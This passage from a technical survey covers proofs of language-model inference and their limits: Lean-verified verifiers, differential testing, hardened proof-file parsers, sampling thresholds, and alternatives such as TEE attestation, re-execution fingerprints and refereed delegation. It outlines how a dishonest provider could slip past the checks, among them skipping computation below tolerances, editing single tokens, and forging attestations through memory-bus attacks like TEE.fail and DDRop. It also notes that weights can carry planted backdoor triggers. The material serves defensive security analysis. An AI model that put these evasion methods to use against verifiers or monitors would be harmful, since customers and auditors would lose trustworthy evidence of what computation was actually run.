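FlashProve-Next has 28 Lean modules with 696 declarations (definitions and theorems). Nineteen modules, with 219 declarations, cover the mathematics of the protocol. The other nine mostly cover verifiers that read actual bytes, as a real program must. None of the declarations contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and they use only Lean's standard axioms.

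These counts don't measure how much of the system the theorems cover. The Lean verifiers handle four of the six proof formats in Song's software, and the format for language-model inference is one of the two still missing. Two modelling choices also limit the end-to-end theorem. It takes the cryptographic assumptions as explicit hypotheses, and its error bound includes a free term that covers whatever the proofs leave open. The soundness of the spot checks on encoded data is also an assumption.

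Song also wrote a fast verifier in Rust and a separate reference verifier in Python. On a small test circuit, the Rust program checks an 8 MiB proof file in 10.1 milliseconds and the Python one in 118.4. The Rust program cannot yet handle proofs of full replies because they have 12 rounds of challenges. For now, a customer would have to check those with another Python program, which has no Lean theorem and takes about 11 seconds for the smallest model.

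| Program | What it checks | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve's Lean verifier | FlashProve proofs, slowly | Theorem that it accepts only what the soundness theorem covers |
| FlashProve's C++ verifier | FlashProve proofs, in daily use | Same verdict as the Lean verifier on every test proof |
| FlashProve-Next's Lean verifiers | Four of six formats | Theorems with explicit assumptions |
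| FlashProve-Next's Rust verifier | All six formats, but not full replies | Memory safety; tests with forged and malformed files |
| FlashProve-Next's Python program for full replies | Full replies | Tests with honest and cheating provers |

The gap between theorem and program is smaller when the theorem is about the production code itself. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) use tools that translate a Rust function into a Lean function. Engineers then specify what the function should compute, often by reference to a library of formal cryptography. People or AI systems supply the proof, and Lean's kernel checks it. The team applied this method to eight components of RISC Zero and Plonky3, a toolkit for building proof systems, including field arithmetic, the check of a Merkle path, and the step that shrinks committed data from round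 to round.

One of the functions sets how much to shrink the data in a given round. It returns the smallest of three limits, measured in exponents of two: a general maximum, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the next size at which new data join. If the data have size $2^{20}$, the final size is $2^5$, new data join at $2^{17}$ and the general maximum is 4, the limits are 4, 15 and 3, so the function returns 3. In February 2026, an AI prover called Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the general maximum, and then that it never exceeds the distance to the final size.

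The translation forces the proof to deal with overflow. If the current exponent were 5 and the final one 8, a Rust program compiled with the default release settings would compute $5 - 8$ as 18,446,744,073,709,551,613. In the translated code, the subtraction fails explicitly. Aleph's second theorem therefore assumes that the current exponent is larger than the final one, and the rest of the program has to guarantee this.

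The same theorem shows why people have to read the Lean statement and not just its description. The statement printed in the paper applies only when no new data join later, a restriction the English summary doesn't mention. The code makes it clear that the bound also holds when new data do join, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

So far the method has been used on components, but not on a whole verifier. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis which found that Hax, one of the translators, changes the meaning of some Rust patterns, and they avoid those patterns. Their tools do not cover unsafe Rust, in which the programmer turns off some of the compiler's memory checks. When a translator cannot handle a function, the engineers sometimes rewrite it more simply. The theorem then applies to the rewritten function, so someone still has to compare that version with the original.

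Succinct follows a similar approach for circuits. According to Reservoir's *SP1 Lean*, its theorems start from the constraints SP1 actually enforces, which are written in Rust. These translators don't help with a C++ program like FlashProve's fast verifier. An alternative is to prove theorems about the machine code, which would also remove the need to trust the compiler. Lean (2026), an overview on the language's website, mentions the Kraken project, which models the instructions of common x64 processors in Lean. The overview also cautions that one standard way of turning code into theorems to prove has not scaled well in proof assistants.

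### Comparing two verifiers

Until someone proves a theorem about the fast C++ verifier, the main evidence for it is *differential testing*, running two programs on the same inputs and looking for differences. If the C++ verifier accepts a file that FlashProve's Lean verifier rejects, the C++ verifier may have a bug that a forger can exploit. In the opposite case, it may be rejecting an honest provider's valid proof, but it has not accepted anything false.

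Agreement on many tests gives limited assurance. If the C++ verifier wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of the kind of files testers try, the chance that $N$ independent tests all miss this is $(1-f)^N$. For $f = 0.03\%$ and $N = 10{,}000$, that chance is about 5%, so after 10,000 agreements the testers can be fairly confident that $f$ is below 0.03%. But a forger doesn't pick files the way testers do and needs only one that the verifier wrongly accepts.

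The Fiat-Shamir transform makes random changes to a proof less useful as tests. Suppose the fast verifier omits the addition check $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = c$ in the first round of a sumcheck, and a tester changes a number in $s_1$ at random. Both verifiers hash the changed message and get a new challenge that doesn't match the rest of the proof. Both therefore reject the proof, so the test doesn't reveal the missing check.

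To expose it, the tester needs a prover that claims a false total $c$ but sends the polynomial for the true one, then computes all later messages from the new challenges. Every later check passes, so the fast verifier accepts, but the reference verifier rejects. If both programs also record each challenge, hash and intermediate claim, testers can see a difference even when the verdicts match.

Because a proof is a file, the two verifiers can still be compared after the software is in use. A customer can act on the fast C++ verifier's result at once, and later run the Lean verifier on a random sample of accepted proofs, or on every proof behind an important decision. For replies that pass this second check, the customer depends on Lean's compiler instead of the C++ code.

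### Code that the prover and verifier share

Soundness requires only the verifier to be right, but sharing code with the prover can hide the verifier's bugs. If both programs call the same faulty routine, honest proofs pass and there is no warning. Separate implementations usually expose an error in the verifier's version, because honest proofs fail and somebody investigates.

Suppose the prover and verifier both use a hash routine that drops the last incomplete block of its input. They still get the same challenges, but the data in that block no longer affect them, so a forger can change the data after learning the challenge. For a standard hash function, checking the routine against the published test values would reveal the mistake. Checking a custom hash mode, like the one in Sable, requires a second, independent implementation to compare against.

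An error in field arithmetic may be harder to find. If a multiplication routine mishandles a carry for one pair of numbers in a trillion, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a forger who knows about the error can steer the computation towards such a pair. A machine-checked proof covers every pair. Klaus and colleagues applied their pipeline to Plonky3's arithmetic for a field called KoalaBear, which uses the same prime as Sable, but Sable's arithmetic code would need its own proof.

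If one program generates the exponential table for the prover, the verifier and the registry, a wrong entry appears in all three copies and their digests still match. The proofs are then valid for a slightly different function from the one in the specification. A shared parser, the code that reads a proof file, might treat a missing list as an empty one. Honest proofs always contain the list of spot checks, so nobody notices the bug. If a forger leaves the list out, the verifier checks no entries and finds no error.

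Gunton found that the same step of SP1's jump instruction was missing from the circuit, the code that fills in the prover's table, and the program that executes the instructions beforehand, so comparing the three would not have revealed the error. The official RISC-V test suite exposed it because the suite's expected results come from a separate reference model. SP1 passed 62 of the 64 tests. One failure was due to this error, and the other was an instruction that SP1 had never implemented.

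In a comparable test for inference proofs, someone who has not seen the prover's code would use the specification to write a plain program that runs the integer version of the model. The program's tokens and intermediate values should match the prover's exactly.

Song enforces some independence with a script that examines the Python reference verifier's source code and confirms that it imports nothing from the prover. This rules out shared modules, but not copied code or a misunderstanding that the same author carried into both programs. Two verifiers written by different people are better evidence, especially if their authors worked from the written specification without consulting each other.

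### Proof files from an attacker

A verifier has to read megabytes of data from a provider that the customer may distrust. Suppose a proof file begins with the number of hashes that follow, and a C++ verifier reserves memory for 1,000 hashes but copies however many the file contains. If there are more than 1,000, the extra data overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A skilled attacker may be able to choose that data so that the program reports acceptance or runs the attacker's commands on the customer's computer. The soundness theorem does not protect against this, because the machine is no longer running the verifier that the theorem describes.

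Memory-safe languages prevent this. Song's Rust verifier uses a compiler setting that forbids unsafe code anywhere in the program, and it has no outside libraries that could introduce it. Ordinary Lean code has similar protection. But memory safety does not prevent logic errors. If a Rust program adds 200 and 56 in a single byte, a normal release build gives 0, and a verifier that computed its number of spot checks this way would make no checks.

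A strict file format gives an attacker fewer ways to attack the verifier. Files in Song's standard format for inference proofs are always 8,388,608 bytes long and contain no inner length fields that could be false. The verifier rejects any file that has a different size or nonzero bytes in the padding at the end. Before decoding the proof, it compares the fingerprints of the circuit and the statement with the values the customer expects. It also checks every number in the circuit description against fixed limits, so a description can't make it reserve a terabyte of memory. In Song's tests, the verifier rejected malformed descriptions without crashing.

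Early checks of this kind also save time. FlashProve's fast verifier needs about 21 seconds per proof on a single processor thread, so an attacker could keep one thread busy all day with about 4,100 files that fail only at the end. A service that checks proofs for many customers should limit memory, time and the number of files per sender, and run the verifier in a separate process with no access to the network or other customers' data. The software that calls the verifier must treat a crash or time-out as a rejection, because otherwise a forger could get a reply accepted by crashing the verifier.

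## What does an accepted proof say about the reply?

If the verifier has no bugs, the customer has the right weight commitment, and the constraints describe exactly the intended computation, then an accepted proof establishes only its statement. The three systems from November 2026 prove statements that differ a good deal from each other and from Anthropic's description of proofs of inference as a way to show that a particular model produced each response.

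| | FlashProve, default policy | FlashProve, optional policy | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens covered | One | Every token of a stored reply | Every token of the reply | Whole reply, through random samples |
| Rule for a token | Highest score | Within set limits of the highest score | Highest score, or the draw that the seed determines | Committed sampling rule, which just under half of the tokens may break |
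| Is sampling checked? | No | No | Yes | Yes, up to the threshold |
| Is the end of the reply checked? | No | No | Yes | Yes, against a committed stop rule |
| Version of the model | Integer | Integer | Integer | Floating-point, with rounding tolerances; just under half of the computation may be bad |

### One token or the whole reply

By default, FlashProve proves that the committed model, given a certain text, ranks a certain token first as the next one. The text is an input and may consist of a customer's question and the first 299 tokens of an answer, in which case the proof covers only the 300th. The proof would be just as valid if a cheaper model had written the other 299 or a person had made them up. Ticong warns businesses that verifying part of a reply does not authenticate the rest.

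Covering a 300-token answer one token at a time would take 300 proofs, or nearly 6 GB of data. The optional policy covers all the tokens in a single proof. This adds little work, because a model that reads a finished text computes scores for the next token at every position. The researchers measured no difference in speed, according to Ticong.

However, the optional policy allows tokens that score below the highest, within limits that someone has to choose. An accepted proof then shows that the text scores within those limits under the committed model, regardless of who or what wrote it. A customer who doesn't know the limits can't tell how strong that guarantee is.

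Neither policy checks sampling. Infobae reports that FlashProve's proofs assume deterministic decoding, so they may not cover a randomly sampled reply. Suppose a model assessing a loan application gives "approve" a probability of 55% and "reject" 45%. Under honest sampling, each answer would come up about half the time. A provider that always picked "reject" could pass the looser check every time if the limits allow tokens that close to the most likely one.

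FlashProve also doesn't check where a reply ends. Suppose the model writes "You can take these two medicines together unless you have kidney disease", and the provider cuts the sentence after "together". Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts such a fragment as a shorter reply. A customer could in principle also ask for a proof that the model's top choice after the last word is the token that ends a reply, and no such proof exists for the shortened sentence.

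### Sable's rules for stopping and sampling

In Sable, a reply must run to its first stop token or to the maximum length set in the decoding rule. If the provider cuts the sentence about the medicines after "together", it fails this test unless the maximum length falls there. Solberg included this requirement because without it, every beginning of a valid reply would also be valid.

Sable also proves that the random choices were made correctly. Suppose only three tokens have a realistic chance at some position. Sable's table turns their scores into whole-number weights, always 4,096 for the top token, and here 2,048 and 1,024 for the other two. The weights add up to 7,168. The first token gets the numbers from 0 to 4,095, the second gets 4,096 to 6,143, and the third gets 6,144 to 7,167. A hash of the seed and the position yields a fraction between 0 and 1, say 0.7. Multiplying it by 7,168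 and rounding down gives 5,017, which is in the second token's range. The statement is false if the reply has any other token at this position, even the one with the highest score.

The customer's nonce goes into the seed, so the provider can't steer this choice. But an accepted proof doesn't show that a sampled reply is typical. With another nonce, the fraction might have been 0.9, and the model would have written the third token. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice therefore needs many replies to the same prompt, each with a fresh nonce and its own proof.

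In a longer conversation, the prompt for the latest request includes the earlier replies, and a Sable proof takes the prompt as given. If the provider's second answer came from another model, a proof of the third answer won't reveal it, so the customer needs a proof for each answer. FlashProve-Next's statement also contains a session identifier and values that link each request to the state of the conversation before it.

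### Thresholds in FlashProve-Next

The statement FlashProve-Next proves also covers hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, but it allows a share of errors. Song notes that under the default thresholds of 0.5, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still comply.

The spot checks will catch many providers that stay below the thresholds. If a share $x$ of the tokens is bad, $k$ random samples all miss them with probability $(1-x)^k$. At the default setting for proofs without an outside source of randomness, Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups. With 5% bad tokens, a provider has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection per attempt. But it can change a random value in its commitment and try again, and would get through after about 220 attempts on average. At or above the thresholds, even $2^{64}$ attempts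 are almost certain to fail.

A stricter threshold requires more samples, and the cost of proving grows roughly in proportion:

| Threshold | Samples in total | Proving cost relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song chose the default with cost-cutting in mind. A provider that sends a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly all of the computation bad. Compressing the numbers in every matrix product made 68% of the computation bad, or 100% counting later steps that depend on a bad result. Replacing 49% of the tokens would require the provider to keep both models in memory and would save at most half the computation.

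This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who wants to change what a reply says. Deleting the word "not" from a 1,000-token contract review saves no computation and may reverse the advice. If the deletion leaves one token that breaks the sampling rule, 105 samples miss it 90% of the time. Lowering the threshold enough to guarantee detection would take about 73,000 samples, so checking every token would be less work. Song lists small changes like this among the things its system does not protect against, whereas Sable's statement becomes false if a single token is wrong.

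### How close is the integer version to the original?

FlashProve and Sable prove replies from an integer version of the model, but published test results and customers' experience usually come from the floating-point original. Solberg compared the two versions of three models on WikiText-2; MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from many subjects; and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

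| Model | Positions with the same top token (WikiText-2) | MMLU score, original and integer | GSM8K score, original and integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 83.2% and 81.8% | 88.6% and 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 81.8% and 80.4% | 93.9% and 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 79.6% and 78.0% | 92.7% and 91.4% |

The scores differ by less than two percentage points, even though the top token differs at one in every six to nine positions. A different token need not change the answer, since a solution can begin with "First" or "We" and reach the same number. The integer version is most likely to give a different answer where the original model was undecided. On a sample of MMLU questions, the probability ratio between the top two answers was off by a factor of about 6 to 10 in the integer versions. In the original Qwen2.5-32B, the top answer was typically about 4,000 times as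 likely as the next, so an error of this size seldom changed the result. In the Qwen3 models, the typical ratio was around 300, and more answers changed.

Some loss is normal when providers compress models to save money. Two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions and lost at most 0.2 points on MMLU, so Sable's version is noticeably further from the original than either. Solberg traced 37% of the excess prediction error in Sable's version to rounding the attention numbers that determine how much each token influences the others. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits instead of 8 in that step would make proving take 1.3 times as long for 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long for 16,384.

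The two versions can also score similarly but behave differently. On GSM8K, the original Qwen3-32B started 92 of its 1,319 answers with informal reasoning ("Okay, let's see...") instead of solving the problem directly. The integer version did so in 527. A company that had tested the original for tone or length would get a model that behaves differently, and its proofs would still be valid. Evaluators should test the integer version if that is what customers get. For FlashProve, Solberg notes that Anthropic published how often the top token differs but no results on tasks like these.

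### Why an honest provider may be unable to prove its reply

Suppose a provider serves the advertised floating-point model with greedy decoding, and at some point the model gives "about" a score of 9.41 and "roughly" 9.40. The server sends "about". In the integer version, which counts scores in steps of 1/256, "about" gets 2,401 and "roughly" gets 2,414, so greedy decoding picks "roughly". The statement that the integer version produced "about" is therefore false, and soundness prevents even this honest provider from proving it.

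One such token rules out a proof of the whole reply. All 192 stored floating-point replies in FlashProve's test contained at least one, although Ticong notes that the researchers scored these replies without running the full cryptographic verification.

Rounding can also change which token is sampled. If it shifts the boundary between two tokens' ranges from 4,096 to 4,090 and the random number is 4,093, the two versions choose different tokens even with the same seed.

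Serving the integer version itself, as Sable requires, avoids the problem at the price of some accuracy.

A looser rule, like the one in FlashProve's optional policy, lets the provider keep using the floating-point model. But its limits must be wide enough to accept honest replies, which may differ more from the integer version's replies than a compressed model's differ from the original's. FlashProve's disagreement rates are 6.8% and 9.4%, compared with 4.5% and 6.1% for the two 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B. These figures come from different models, but they suggest that, under a rule that counts mismatches, it would be hard to tell an honest provider from one that had secretly compressed the model.

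FlashProve-Next avoids the integer version by checking each sampled operation against the floating-point values the server recorded. In Song's measurements on five models, all 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic and 1.96 million rows of other operations from honest runs were within the tolerances.

But a tolerance wide enough to accept all honest rounding also lets a provider deliberately skip some computation. The provider can leave out earlier tokens that receive almost no attention, because this changes the result no more than rounding would. Song estimated that on Qwen3-4B, a provider that knew in advance which tokens to skip could save at most 12 to 15% of the computation for contexts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34 to 55% for contexts of 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more intermediate value reduced these ranges to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%.

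Song also describes a more contrived cheat that could remove about 92% of the work on the earlier part of a context in an 80-layer model, while the system would count only about 4% of the computation as bad. These figures are estimates, and nobody has measured how much worse the replies would be. Song leaves the cheat outside the guarantee because its only purpose would be to get past these particular checks.

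### Possession of a valid computation

An accepted proof shows that the prover had a set of intermediate values that connects the prompt to the reply under the stated rules. Song writes that the statement being proved is "not about which GPU executed what". The provider may have answered from a data centre in another country or hired another company to do the work. A customer whose contract requires processing within the European Union needs other evidence of where the processing took place.

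The proof also doesn't show when the computation was run. With greedy decoding, the same prompt always produces the same reply, so a provider can store a reply with its Sable proof and send both to the next customer who asks the same question. Solberg considers this harmless because a new computation would give the same text. With sampling, the reply depends on the customer's nonce, so the provider can't determine the reply before the nonce arrives.

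The proof also doesn't show which program first generated the tokens. In *speculative decoding*, a common way to speed up a service, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those that fit its sampling rule. Sable's statement is true if every token in the final reply is the one the committed model would have chosen, whether or not another model drafted it. Song applies the same principle to a provider that generates the entire reply with a cheap model and then runs the real one over it. Any tokens that break the sampling rule count towards the threshold, and if there are none, the provider has done nothing wrong.

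If a model's weights are public, anyone with a suitable graphics processor can make a proof. A Sable proof that Qwen2.5-32B wrote a paragraph therefore doesn't show that a particular hosting company sent it. In a dispute, the customer would also need evidence linking the reply to the company, such as the company's digital signature on the message.

Song argues that a provider gains nothing by computing the values after the fact, since that takes at least as much work as honest inference. Honest inference here means running the committed model efficiently. In July 2026, Gong, Liu and Li found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that committed weights can require far less work than the declared architecture suggests.

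### Accuracy and safety

If the committed model's top choice after "The capital of Australia is" were "Sydney", the provider could prove that reply as easily as a correct one. Ticong notes that accuracy, safety and suitability for a business task need separate evaluation. If someone planted a hidden trigger in the weights before the provider committed to them, and the trigger later causes a harmful reply, a proof will confirm that the reply came from the committed model.

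An accepted proof can still help explain an incident. If a customer receives dangerous instructions with a valid Sable proof, investigators can rule out that someone altered the text in transit or that a cheaper model wrote it. They can then examine the model's training and the prompt.

The prompt may contain false information. If a search tool returns a forged web page and the model summarises it faithfully, the computation is still correct. Song excludes the truth of tool results from FlashProve-Next's guarantee. The guarantee also excludes text from another model, such as a summary of the hidden reasoning, unless the provider publishes a separate commitment for that model.

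A proof can also mislead people who see the reply without its prompt. An alarming paragraph may be a genuine output of a well-known model, written because the prompt asked for a villain's speech. Under FlashProve's default policy, the proof may cover only the word "Yes" at the end of a dialogue that somebody invented.

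## How do other ways of checking inference divide the trust, and what does each cost?

A full inference proof takes dozens of times as much GPU time as generating the reply it covers. Providers can offer evidence that takes less computation, but each alternative requires the verifier to trust something extra, such as the provider's own software, a chip maker's keys or a second server.

### Signed receipts

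The method with the least overhead is a digital signature. For each request, the provider's server hashes the model's name, the prompt and the reply, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In Ed25519, a common scheme, a signature is 64 bytes long and takes well under a millisecond to compute.

The receipt shows who vouches for the reply but not how the server computed it. If a configuration error sends requests to the wrong model, the server signs that model's replies under the advertised model's name. The verifier must therefore trust the provider's whole serving system, even when the provider is the party under suspicion.

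Receipts are more useful when the customer trusts the developer but not the companies in between. A routing service that secretly uses a cheaper model can't forge the developer's signature. A receipt also stops a provider from later denying that it sent a reply, which an inference proof alone does not do.

### Attested hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a computer, with encrypted memory, that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. It can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted, as Schneier explained in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines in this way, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to GPUs. In outline, a customer would check such a server as follows:

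1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the provider starts the protected virtual machine, trusted firmware hashes its initial contents, including the operating system and the inference program. This hash is the *measurement*.
3. The customer sends a nonce. The virtual machine creates an encryption key and requests a report.
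4. The processor's trusted software signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version, the nonce and a hash of the encryption key. This step is called *attestation*.
5. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the measurement with that of a program that somebody they trust has examined. Only then does the customer encrypt the prompt and send it.

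If the virtual machine loads the weights after it starts, the measurement doesn't cover them. The inference program then has to hash the weights itself and compare the result with the weight commitment.

Attestation shows which program ran, so a wrong answer caused by a bug in that program still gets a valid attestation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. If those servers had run in TEEs, the faulty replies would have come with valid attestations. Under Sable's rules, no valid proof would exist for a reply in which the bug had changed a token.

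The customer therefore has to trust the inference code with its libraries and drivers, the firmware, the processor's design and the manufacturer's keys. A random hardware error can also go unnoticed, because the report doesn't depend on the computation's results. The customer doesn't need the weights, but someone independent has to inspect the measured code, which may be proprietary. But ordinary inference software runs with few changes and at close to its usual speed. TEEs can also protect secrets, and Anthropic has described plans to use them to secure model weights and users' data.

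### Attacks on attestation

In October 2025, researchers published an attack that anyone with access to the server can carry out. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between the processor and memory and records the traffic. The researchers built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

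The recorded data are encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. When Intel's software signs something, it repeatedly fetches entries from a small table, and a secret number determines which ones. The attackers needed to watch only one signature to recognise the entries by their ciphertexts, work out the secret number, and obtain a signing key from it.

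With such a key, they could sign a report for any code on any machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer, while their own ran an interface to a language model without protection. Schneier notes that the attack takes three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel, but a provider already has that control over its own servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that TEE.fail came a few weeks after Battering RAM and WireTap, two attacks on systems with older DDR4 memory.

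Both manufacturers told the researchers that such attacks were out of scope. AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. Intel indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors.

TEE.fail only reads memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) uses a board, with parts costing $159, to block selected writes to memory. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date. On Intel TDX, an attacker can start a virtual machine with a backdoor, use the blocked writes to gain access to its control data, and replace its measurement with that of a legitimate program. The processor then signs a valid report with the false measurement. A provider could therefore run a cheaper model and present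 the attestation of the audited server.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that Intel and AMD said this attack, too, is outside their threat models because it requires physical access. A simple software patch is not feasible. Starting in December 2025, AMD issued updates for a different physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the chip's security processor, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists that attack as outside the threat model too.

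The manufacturers' position makes sense for a customer who trusts the people guarding the data centre but not the software on its machines, but it doesn't help someone who suspects the data centre's owner. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now try to verify that a processor is in a secure location, or accept only listed processors. Relying on these checks means also trusting whoever controls the location.

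Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that worked every time, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. AMD's design treats the motherboard's firmware as untrusted because cloud companies control it, but relied on that firmware to lock the settings that route memory traffic inside the processor. If the firmware skipped this step, an attacker could discard the writes that set up the memory protection, and then read the virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation.

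AMD could fix this flaw in firmware. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists updates from November 2025 onwards and, for most of the processors, the minimum version that a report should show. A customer who doesn't check the version gets no benefit from the fix. In September 2026, XCA's *Mior* described another software-only attack that misuses the same routing. This one diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls.

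The customer's connection to the server can also be insecure. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data to a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

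### Re-execution and fingerprints

An auditor who has the weights can rerun the model and compare results. With ordinary floating-point inference, an exact comparison often fails even when the provider is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different replies. Special kernels can remove this variation if both sides use the same software on the same type of device. Otherwise, the auditor needs a test that tolerates small differences.

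Token-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues developed, relies on the way most inference software samples tokens. The software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $T$ the temperature, and $g_i$ noise that depends only on the random seed. The auditor uses the same seed, so only differences in the scores can lead to a different choice. It feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating the text.

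Suppose the provider sent "about", and the auditor's totals are 9.71 for "about" and 9.72 for "roughly". The gap of 0.01 looks like rounding, whereas a gap of 3 would suggest another model or another seed. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from runs on trusted hardware.

Provider and auditor agreed on more than 98% of tokens. With 300 tokens, the test separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the honest one almost perfectly. Subtle changes were harder to detect. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because the differences between the GPUs were about as large as the effect of the temperature change.

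Other methods compare activations, the intermediate values inside the model. TOPLOC has the provider send a compact record of the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer. Karvonen and colleagues argue that its single threshold for all models is too coarse to detect compression. Their method, Activation-DiFR, shrinks the activations with a random projection and detects 4-bit compression from only two tokens. Records like these usually add 5 to 20 bytes per token.

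However, activation fingerprints don't show that the model generated the text. A provider can write any text, run the correct model over it, and send fingerprints that match. Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens and requires no extra data from the provider.

These tests tend to catch a persistent fault in the provider's software, even an accidental one, but they may miss a rare fault. For example, if the auditor caps each gap at 10 and averages over 1,000 tokens, one replaced token can raise the average by at most 0.01. The trusted base includes the threshold and the auditor's own copy of the model and inference software. If both sides run the same buggy software, their results agree and the test passes.

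The auditor needs the weights and the complete prompt, including hidden instructions. For an open model, anyone with enough hardware can run the test. Karvonen and colleagues cite hosts of the open model Kimi K2 whose tool use was only 61 to 72% similar to that of a reference version. For a closed model, only the developer or an evaluator with access can run the test.

A customer can compare many of a service's replies statistically with those of a reference model, without the provider's cooperation. For each prompt, one test draws a single reply from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the reference model. The test can detect that the service differs overall from the reference model, but it can't verify that any particular reply came from that model.

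### At least one honest party

Re-execution also works for a client that can't run the model, if two servers can and at least one of them is honest. This is called *refereed delegation*. If the servers return the same reply, the client accepts it. Otherwise, the client or another referee determines which server is wrong.

Suppose the computation has a million operations, and each server commits to the state after every one. The referee first compares the states after operation 500,000. If they match, the servers diverge later; otherwise, they diverged at or before that operation. After 20 such comparisons, the referee has found one operation for which the servers agree on the input but not on the output, and performs it itself. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* includes a protocol of this kind for neural networks. Some blockchain systems, such as Arbitrum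 and Optimism, settle disputes in a similar way.

This method requires trusting the referee and assuming that one server is both honest and correct. Two honest servers with the same faulty kernel would agree on a wrong reply. Solberg notes that the computation also has to be deterministic, since rounding differences would otherwise cause disputes between honest servers. An integer version of the model would satisfy this condition.

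The client pays for at least two runs of the model, and both servers need the weights. A company with a secret model is unlikely to give it to an independent competitor, so the method suits open models best. VeriLLM, a protocol for decentralised networks, similarly requires at least one of the nodes that recheck a reply to be honest.

### Spot checks of a committed trace

*Towards Verifiable AI*, from March 2026, also presents a method for a single, untrusted server. The prover runs the model once and uses a Merkle tree to commit to the *trace*, the list of all activations. The verifier picks a random output value and asks the prover to open it, along with the activations and weights that determine it. If the arithmetic is correct, the verifier randomly picks one of those activations and checks it the same way. The verifier continues back through the layers until it reaches the prompt.

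The path has to run all the way back because two different models' activations often differ noticeably only in the late layers. A single check at a random place might land in an early layer and miss the difference.

This reduces the prover's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. The verifier doesn't need a copy of the model, but the opened values reveal parts of the weights and activations. As with a full proof, the verifier doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware or software.

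The guarantee is much weaker, however. It covers a provider that substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently. It also depends on statistical properties that the researchers confirmed for ResNet-18 image classifiers and Llama-2-7B. They tried several ways of forging a trace, including gradient descent, and none escaped detection, but other attacks might.

A small fault will usually go undetected. Suppose a bit flip changes one of the 4,096 activations in a layer, and the rest of the computation follows correctly from the wrong value. A random path checks one activation in that layer, so it has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the error. It would take about 2,800 paths to have an even chance of finding it. The method therefore best suits repeated audits of a provider that would be penalized if caught.

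### What a full proof costs

Anthropic measured FlashProve on one H100 GPU with 24 processor cores, using the 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. The prover needs about 290 GB of system memory. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that a single request reaches 17 tokens per second, so a full window of 1,024 tokens takes about a minute. Batching 24 requests raises the total speed to 111 tokens per second, but the batch takes about 223 seconds. A batch of 64 reaches 123 tokens per second but is unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory.

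These figures count every token the prover processes, including the prompt. Under the default policy, a batch of 24 yields only 24 certified tokens in nearly four minutes.

The frequently quoted overhead of 70 to 95 times compares FlashProve's GPU time with that of vLLM, a popular serving program, on eight H100s. Help Net Security reports 72 times across runs and 94 at the heaviest load. The baseline ran the model with 8-bit numbers and, according to Ticong, measured prompt processing. Generating tokens takes longer than reading them, so the overhead for generated text would be lower. If generation takes three to five times as long, the overhead would be roughly 14 to 32 times.

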